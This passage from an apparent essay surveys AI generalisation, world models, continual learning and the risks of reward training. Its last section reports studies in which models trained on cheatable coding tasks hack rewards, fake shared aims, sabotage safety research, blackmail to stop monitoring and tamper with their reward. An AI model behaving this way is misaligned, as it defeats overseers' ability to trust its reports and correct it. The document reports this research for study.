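A more serious doubt is whether the games were still a new kind of problem by the time models mastered them. ARC Prize kept the test games private but published their format and some examples, so companies could have trained on thousands of similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 roughly tied with two other models, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated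 the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same type, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

The ARC Prize's own list of scores contains similar evidence. The models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of puzzles (83.9% and 81.7%), but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. The list does not give the setup for each score, and memory could explain part of the gap. Still, Inkling's skill at working out a rule from a few examples evidently did not give it much skill at exploring a game.

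A high score on new puzzles does not require broad skill either. A model with 76 million adjustable weights could not do most of what a chatbot does, but Faisal reports that one that size, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry of the 2025 contest had scored 24% on the private ranking.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 have weakened the claim that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar game quickly. They are weaker evidence that these models can learn unfamiliar work, because the test's games have fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It plans to launch a new test in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

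### Whether practice creates skill or draws it out

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could teach a model something new, or make it more likely to use a method it already knew. If it only does the second, more RLVR will make models more reliable without taking them far beyond what they learned in pretraining.

Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after such training, and gave each one many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of solving a problem is:

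pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model is tested on 100 problems. Before training, it has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, it has a 50% chance on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, the original model solves about four and the trained model about 30. With 100 attempts at each, the trained model solves 60 and the original solves nearly all of its 80, because its chance of solving each one at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99.

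Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Training seemed to make the models better at finding some solutions and worse at finding others.

Lucky guesses could explain part of the result. Answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they examined, so guessing does not seem to explain the whole result.

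Researchers at Nvidia replied that the training in such studies had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts the original was given. The gains were largest on tasks where the original was weakest. On tasks the original already did well, longer training added little to the range of problems the model could solve, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

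So RLVR can create new skills, at least in small models and on the kinds of task used in training. Neither experiment shows that these skills spread to distant fields such as management.

The distinction also matters less for long tasks, where errors compound. If training raises a model's accuracy per step from 80% to 99%, its chance of completing a 100-step argument rises from about one in five billion to more than one in three. The model may have learned no new kind of step, but it can now complete arguments that were practically impossible for it before.

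A similar dispute followed OpenAI's first famous mathematical result of 2026, its disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that a mathematician got the same disproof from a model already on sale, after telling it that a disproof existed and asking for a few profound ideas. The older model apparently had the ability but needed a hint. But the hint was valuable, because it revealed that the conjecture was false, and most mathematicians would have tried to prove it.

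### The Riemann hypothesis

Famous open problems are a better test of novelty than puzzles in one respect, because no complete solution can be in the training data. But critics could reasonably suspect that AI was solving only the problems that suited it. That objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a sign of very advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035. Five weeks before, the mathematician Terence Tao had said the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050.

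According to Levent Alpöge, he had in mind two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then suggested carrying the argument through by repeating a known operation, called a theta lift, about √X times to control the primes up to a number X. For primes up to a million, that is about 1,000 repetitions. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He also describes the proof as a descendant of an older argument, so it combines new ideas with existing ones, as most human mathematics does.

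The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI had also published 706 significant mathematical results at once in October.

This is very strong evidence that skill can spread within mathematics, from problems with known answers to problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century. It is much weaker evidence about work that nobody can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI for decades, thinks the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He counts improving AI as testable work, which matters for the danger even if the skill spreads no further.

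### LeCun's reply

Elon Musk called the proof the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun replied on November 22 that AI still could not manage "level-5" driving, in which a car drives itself anywhere a person could. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training (NDTV, 2026).

His reply makes one claim about what machines can do and another about how quickly they learn. The claim about ability is only partly right. Waymo already carries paying passengers without a driver, but only in places it has prepared for, so its service falls short of level 5. The claim about learning is stronger, because a teenager needs far less driving practice than Waymo's cars did. The teenager also has years of other experience, but very little of it was driving, so using it to learn to drive is an example of skill spreading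 from one activity to another.

Driverless cars also give little support to the view that language models are becoming general. Waymo's cars run on a different system from the Claude model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and neither system does the other's task. Ng would expect specialised successes like these.

Robots are a better test, because companies now use general language models to control them. Robots usually learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. This can work very well for a fixed job, though not perfectly. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a task its developers had chosen, with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude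 Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Claude Fable 5.2 offers the most direct evidence that skill can spread to the physical world. Anthropic says the model became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do, according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. It used robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also beat most systems built specifically for robots.

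GPT-6 Astra came close to Fable 5.2 on a demanding coding test, scoring 65.5% against 69.9%. If general skill alone explained Fable 5.2's result on RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra would probably have done better there than it did. The size of the gap suggests that Anthropic's training included something relevant to robots, even if not those exact tasks. The evidence fits partial spread, from related practice to new tasks, better than it fits skill spreading to everything or not at all.

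The results also depend on how much of the movement the model has to control. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separate controller that handled the movement. Newer models were much better at adjusting their strategies, but none could control a humanoid robot without such a controller. Their performance falls well short of what LeCun says an eight-year-old can do.

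### Checkable work and open-ended work

Mathematics is easier to check than driving, but this common explanation accounts for only part of the contrast between them, because a computer can also detect a crash or a missed turn. The larger difference is that a failed proof has almost no consequences and a model can try again at once, while a failed manoeuvre may kill someone. Simulators help only as far as they match real roads. The Intrinsic Perspective therefore adds a further condition to checkability, that a computer can search through the possible answers.

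Open-ended work has a different problem, because results may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether they are good. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 both kinds of task. He asked it to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console, a project for which he could find no public instructions. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. The task was probably new to the model, but it could rely on its skill with code.

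He also asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to local governments. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, then drew up prices and a marketing plan. This was impressive, but the only real test is whether customers pay for a year, so one trial of this business takes 12 months, whereas a company can rerun a piece of code a million times in training.

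## Whether language models can model the world and learn on the job

An agent that ran Mollick's newsletter for a year would have to predict how subscribers would react to a higher price or a dull issue, and get better at the work over time. These are the two abilities that critics most often say language models lack: a world model and continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge and skill while in use).

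Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers systems that predict how a situation will change, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Some researchers also use it for an internal picture of the current situation, such as which pieces are on a board. Such a picture is less useful for planning than knowing what an action will change, but it is easier to look for inside a network.

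### A board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network solely to predict the next move in Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The training data represented each game only as a list of the squares where players had put their discs. It did not include the rules or even the fact that the board was a grid.

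After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top guess was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top guess was illegal 0.02% of the time.

They then tested whether the network keeps track of the board internally. They trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to use the numbers that the Othello network computes during a game to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26% wrong when it used the numbers from a network that had not learned the game.

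A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. If the network was using this board to choose moves, it should then have predicted the moves legal on the altered board. It nearly always did, averaging 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 positions. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

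### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a larger world, Manhattan, with its 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes from records of real taxi rides and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They then trained three networks to predict the next direction, one on shortest routes, one on shortest routes varied to imitate traffic, and one on random walks through the city.

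The networks chose a legal turn nearly every time, and 97% of the routes from the first network were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the street map that the directions implied. The map from the random-walk network included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors did not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

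They also tested detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one and made it continue from there. The table shows how many routes were still valid.

| The network learned from | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
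| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data had about 38 turns on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of such routes would include at least one. Since 31% of routes failed, a single detour was probably enough to ruin most routes that had one. The network trained on random walks, which included many strange routes, did much better.

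People have often cited this study as evidence that such networks do not learn world models. But in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found that it had an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal numbers whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They also inserted the signal for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersections' signals grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

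The network made illegal turns because it lost track of its position. It keeps the signals for thousands of intersections in a small space, so they overlap. When a long ride was still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training, the signal for the true position faded and the signal for another intersection could overpower it. The network then made a turn that was legal at the other intersection but not at its true position. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the true signal or removed the interference, the network made far fewer illegal moves.

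They also found a separate signal that points towards the destination like a compass. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations, so a good map alone is not enough for navigation.

Beckmann and colleagues have shown that strange behaviour is weak evidence about what a network has learned. But a network's errors still matter in practice, whether it learned a bad map or failed to use a good one. In their detour test, which steered the taxi away from its destination, the network made an illegal move on about a quarter of rides. Their detailed analysis covers the network that handled detours best, and the networks trained on shortest routes may have learned much less of the map.

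### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton later explained that shape with a law of gravity, which also applies to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network could get from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems (about 20 billion tokens). It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

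They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

force ∝ m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

The forces the network predicted were badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues used software to search for a formula that would fit the predictions, and got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same software found the right law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the planets' masses, positions and velocities directly.

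In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the trouble to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network therefore had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training examples so that the network would learn to recover from small errors.

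Liu and colleagues also varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use many, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler had done. When it could use only the most recent ones, it began to represent Newtonian forces. So a transformer can learn Newton's law, but they knew in advance that the law needs only the latest two positions. A scientist looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to try.

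All these networks were small, and each learned from only one kind of data. The Othello network had roughly 25 million weights, and the largest taxi network had 1.5 billion. A leading language model was trained on physics textbooks, so it does not have to infer gravity from a list of positions. It may still apply that knowledge inconsistently. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 logic puzzles about who sits where, and it solved every one. But it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when they left the same seating plans possible. GPT-4 is much weaker than today's models, so the test would have to be run again to show whether they have the same problem.

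In the orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. The networks often got some squares wrong, but the mistaken board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned about as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move, which helps to explain the other results. A more demanding task might therefore make a network learn more of its world.

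### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a version of this idea in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their proof concerns an agent that can reach many different goals, some of which take many steps.

Their theorem applies to a simple kind of world with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and always knows which state it is in. The probability that an action in one state leads to a given next state never changes. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of reaching each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

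Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its world behaves. If an action leads to a certain result with probability P, the error in the estimate of P is limited:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a delivery robot with a 10% failure rate has to pass through a door that opens 70% of the time when the robot presses a button. If the robot can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, an observer can estimate the 70% figure from its choices to within about 22 percentage points. With 101 sub-goals the error is at most seven points, and with 1,001 it is about two.

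To find the figure, a researcher gives the robot either-or goals. For example, the robot succeeds if it turns left and the door then opens at most six times in ten presses of the button, or if it turns right and the door then opens more than six times. Turning right gives it a 65% chance of success, so a competent robot turns right. The researcher then raises the dividing line from six to seven. Turning left now gives a 62% chance, so the robot turns left instead. From this switch, the researcher can tell that the door opens about seven times in ten, without looking inside the robot or at the door.

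Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random world with 20 states and five actions, the agents did well on average but failed completely at some goals. The researchers still recovered fairly accurate models of that world, and the models improved as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot see everything.

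However, the theorem shows only that someone could extract this knowledge from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent may also know nothing about rare events, which can matter a great deal for safety, because it can do well on most goals without that knowledge. The proof assumes that the rules of the world stay the same, which is not true of a market. It also covers only agents that are already competent at long goals, so it does not show whether language models will become competent at them.

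Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. This roughly fits the taxi and orbit studies, in which the networks had to predict only the next item. Today's language-model agents are also trained with rewards on long tasks, which makes it more useful for them to learn what their actions lead to.

The theorem does weaken the distinction between a "language model" and a "world model". If a language-model agent can reliably reach many kinds of distant goal, it must have learned how its surroundings respond to its actions, even if nobody designed it to. If language models cannot learn this, they will not become general agents. LeCun's objection then becomes a question of whether a system learns about the world faster from video than from text and practice. Richens and colleagues think their result favours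 designs with an explicit world model, like LeCun's, because an agent has to learn one anyway.

They also point out that some fields are too complicated or unpredictable to model well in advance. An agent in such a field can be reliable over long periods only if it keeps learning.

### Context, notes and fixed weights

An agent's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it can remember new things only in its context (the record of its current session) and in the notes it saves. When the session ends or the context fills up, the agent loses whatever it has not written down.

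Companies already sell products that work this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file of instructions about a project, and the coding tool Cursor lets users save rules for its agent to follow. Other systems search a large store of past work and put the most relevant parts into the context. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues note in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that researchers now largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing context.

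Many people at the leading companies expect to solve continual learning soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said there was some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. But in April 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still listed it as unsolved.

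### Byrnes on learning to learn

Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like AI to overtake language models, thinks this optimism rests on too narrow an idea of learning. In March 2026 he argued that imitation cannot teach a system how to keep learning. His main concern is whether a system can keep building new concepts, not whether it forgets facts. A 15-year-old who spends 20 years becoming an expert uses each new concept to understand still newer ones, and Byrnes thinks no set of notes would let the teenager skip those years.

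His main example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning. It starts with random weights and plays badly. As it plays, an update rule changes the weights so that later moves score better. Suppose developers train a transformer on a million rounds of this to predict the program's next move, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by itself.

Byrnes accepts that the transformer could play about as well as the program whose moves it was given. But he does not think it would keep improving for another 10 million moves and find strategies that were absent from those it was given. The original program improves because the update rule changes its weights, whereas the transformer was given only the resulting moves. To keep improving, it would have to carry out millions of updates, each depending on the one before, inside a network whose own weights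 never change.

An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it would consider every possible program and eventually find the learning program. A real transformer can find only the calculations that fit inside it. Byrnes says that in practice, the only way to get the result of millions of updates is to run them. A developer who runs them is using the original learning method instead of imitation.

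He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model may be able to imitate someone called Joe both today and after a month of studying an area of mathematics, because it has learned from what people like Joe wrote before and after they studied. But it has no record of how their brains changed in between, so he doubts that it could imitate Joe's development in a field nobody has invented yet.

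Byrnes says this claim does not mean that language models are stupid or prove that they cannot reach superintelligence. He accepts that a model can imitate a small amount of learning within its context, perhaps as much as a person could do in a minute. He also excludes systems in which separate code retrains the model's weights, because the code does the learning in those systems. He also believes that language models could not invent useful concepts and train themselves on them without outside help, but he does not argue for this stronger view in detail.

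### Learning with fixed weights

Several people replied that a model can get around its fixed weights by writing things down. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 48 in the largest taxi network, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in a row. But if it writes down an interim conclusion, it can start the next pass from there. Over thousands of passes, it could build a long chain of new ideas.

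Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data and then put a textbook on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model would fail at hard problems that go beyond the book, because understanding each concept requires understanding the earlier ones, and the model would have to make sense of them all again with the same weights for every token it produces. Any notes it wrote for itself would be more text that it had to interpret in the same way.

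Nobody has run this experiment. One critic agreed that current models would fail it but thought that training by reward could teach later models to write explanations suited to themselves. The critic added that AI research might not need a new field of concepts, because many easy improvements can still be made using existing ones. In that case, language-model agents could automate much of that research even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra.

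GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games with its weights fixed, so learning in context works very well for the rules of a small game. It did much worse when it kept only its written notes, so a model that has to rely on notes can lose a lot of what it has learned. The games are much simpler than a new branch of mathematics, so these results do not settle the disagreement with Byrnes.

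Some researchers have tested his claim more directly by training networks on recordings of other programs learning. In one study, the network improved faster than the original program had. Byrnes objected that the training recordings probably also included the program's later, better play, so the network could have copied the finished strategy. The critic who had cited the study agreed that this was probably right. A better test would end the recordings while the original program was still improving, then check whether the network surpassed the best play in them.

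Another critic described an informal experiment in which a small network imitated a simple method for choosing among slot machines. The network was trained on runs of 50 steps but kept learning successfully until step 100. This suggests that a network can sometimes imitate a way of learning. But the method it copied only has to track how often each machine has been played and what it has paid, while Byrnes is concerned with methods that adjust huge numbers of weights.

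More notes would not answer his objection either. He imagines giving an adult from 30,000 BC a thousand textbooks and asking for a cheaper laser scanner. The books would contain the necessary facts, but the reader would need years of study to understand them. Language models start with far more knowledge than that reader, so notes should help them a lot in familiar fields and much less in new ones.

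### Changing the weights after release

A company can avoid Byrnes's objection by retraining its model on the work the model does. Cursor has done this with its coding model, Composer, using reinforcement learning on data from real users, and has updated the model as often as every five hours. This is continual learning by most definitions, though the company's training system determines what the model learns.

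The method suits coding better than work like the newsletter, where results can take months to appear. It is often unclear which of an agent's experiences should count as good examples. Training on all of them can also damage skills the model already has, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

One way to reduce forgetting is to change only a small part of the model. In sparse memory fine-tuning, the training program updates only the memory slots that respond most strongly to the new material. The Japanese company Sakana AI published another method in February 2026. The method trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of weight changes, which would normally take a long training run. Byrnes does not count this as the kind of learning he means, because he thinks it adds information without building new understanding.

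Other researchers are designing networks that update some of their own weights during use. In test-time training, each new piece of text leads to a small correction:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on the new text

The gradient measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights makes the network slightly better at predicting text of that kind. Google's Nested Learning extends this method to a series of memory blocks that update at different speeds. A fast block can adapt to the current conversation while a slow one builds up knowledge over a much longer period, and some blocks may also adjust their own update rules.

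If such a design worked well, the network would have its own learning process and would no longer have to imitate one with fixed weights. The leading companies have been slow to adopt weight updates during use, mainly because simple versions tend to damage existing skills. But they have a strong reason to keep trying, since AI research is one of the jobs in which people improve most with years of practice. Agents that already help with AI research could also help design better ways for agents to learn.

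A company could copy updated weights to every agent it runs, so mistakes and bad habits would spread as quickly as new skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from an agent's files, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Developers do much of their safety testing before release. A model that changed every five hours would go through more than 30 versions in a week, and the pre-release tests would have covered only the first.

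## Whether training by reward makes agents more dangerous than training by imitation

When Cursor retrains its coding model on its users' work, it rewards the model for good results instead of giving it human examples to copy. AI companies rely on rewards much more than they did a few years ago. This has made their agents more capable but may also have made them more dangerous. A model that learns by predicting human text tends to pick up roughly human ways of acting, including ordinary restraint, while one that learns from rewards picks up whatever behavior is rewarded, even if it lacks that restraint.

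### What each kind of training teaches

The standard example is the boat-racing agent that drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) attributes this to a badly specified reward. A model trained to imitate human players would probably have finished, because most players try to.

Adam Marblestone's remark that the world may have "dodged a bullet" depends on this difference. Human writing contains plenty of cruelty, but the values in it mostly average out to something fairly normal. Transformer points out that the boat's mistake would be much more serious if the task were managing a hospital or running a power grid.

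Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) points out that random actions almost never achieve anything difficult. He thinks only two ways of choosing actions work in practice. An AI can do what a skilled person would do, or it can have a goal and search for actions that achieve it. An AI that copies people also copies their ordinary decency, but one that searches for ways to achieve a goal will be decent only if the goal includes decency.

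In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man queue for ice cream. Most people who see this feel some pull to follow the norm of queuing. An agent without social instincts learns only that queuing leads to ice cream, and it will queue only if that helps it get something it already wants. Byrnes expects such an agent to be callous by default. If its developers penalise lying, it learns not to get caught, and if they reward it for making someone happy, it may drug that person.

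Byrnes's evidence comes mainly from game-playing and planning programs, which do exploit loopholes in their goals but understand very little of the world. A commenter objected that people also pursue results without being ruthless, so a model that starts by imitating them might keep human-like goals as rewards make it more capable. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years. To continue making discoveries, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks those decisions would have to depend on results, and that the influence of human writing would gradually fade. This argument is stronger for the distant future than for an agent that has had a few months of reward training.

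### How far the companies have moved towards reward

Byrnes accepts that current language models mostly seem nice, and he attributes about 99% of their competent behaviour to imitation. He illustrates this with invented odds of solving a hard mathematical problem, starting with 1 in 10⁵⁰ for an untrained network. Pretraining raises the odds to 0.1%, training on human or AI preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to 30%. In this example, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 tenfold improvements in the odds. But the later training turns a model that almost never succeeds into a useful one, and it may also determine which of the model's possible behaviours people see.

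Companies use more computing power for reward training than they used to. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported that they were still spending little on it compared with pretraining. By January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), they were focusing on scaling it up. A month later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced that the company had increased reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model, and had used more computing power on training after pretraining than on pretraining it.

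These figures probably overstate how much rewards change a model. Byrnes believes that RLVR uses most of its computation to generate attempts at tasks and makes relatively few updates to the weights.

Even so, he expects the updates to make models less trustworthy. After pretraining, he says, some of a model's nice behaviour is reliable, and some would give way to betrayal if an opportunity arose. Training on human approval cannot separate the two, because they look the same to the people giving the approval. RLVR then rewards success by any means, which favours the treacherous kind. In his view, companies are trading trustworthiness for competence. Better training tasks would reduce how much trustworthiness is lost for each gain in competence, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate the loss. His proportions are a sketch, so experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect.

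### Whether cheating spreads

A model "hacks" its reward when it earns the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that gives the expected answers to the tests but does not solve the problem. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that allowed such cheating. The models then misbehaved in other ways, including pretending to share their developers' aims and sabotaging safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces much broader misconduct.

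The most reliable fix tested was inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training saying that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the habit no longer spreads to other kinds of misconduct.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with an open model, Llama 3.3. They gave the model 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, along with hints about how to cheat. They then averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse, but those that learned with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

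Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread. Before the reward training, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the models without this preparation, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. The documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct. The model's stated beliefs did not reliably predict how reward training would change it.

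Yudelson and Ivanov got a very different result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks without telling them how to cheat. Both models worked out how, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. The models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks but showed almost no other misconduct. The result was the same for GPT-OSS when the researchers told it during training that cheating was evil.

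Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks instead of a general drive to get rewards. In new settings, the models often tried one trick and gave up. The researchers accept that their training may have been too weak to produce a stronger drive. Their two models did become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate insecure code, so in this case imitation spread bad behaviour more widely than reward did.

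In the largest of these experiments, Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a model in the same class as Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Before this training, it had never made an unauthorised attack in the same simulations.

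But the model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and it couldn't get a high score by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or seek rewards beyond the current task. The damage therefore looks more limited but also harder to find, because ordinary safety tests would mostly miss it.

| Experiment | Training | What spread |
|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | 103 coding problems, with hints about how to cheat | Broader misconduct, unless the researchers used an inoculation prompt |
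| Yudelson and Ivanov | Varied coding tasks, with no hints | Cheating on some other tasks, and almost nothing else |
| Qi and colleagues | 80 of Anthropic's own environments | Serious misconduct, mainly where the model could see a grader |

### Models as characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a theory of why cheating would spread. They think a language model learns during pretraining to write like many different characters, real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each answer that developers reward is therefore evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so on this theory, training a model to do this makes its character worse in general.

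The theory also explains why inoculation works. Praising a child for bullying may make the child a bully, unless the bullying is a role in a school play, in which case the child learns to act. Similarly, a model that cheats with permission has not shown bad character. Researchers also found some evidence for the theory inside GPT-4o, where a pattern of activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters.

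If the theory is right, imitation also passes on human faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Stories about AI are another source of bad examples. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a mention of a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, as in a well-known thought experiment about AI destroying the world. Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data.

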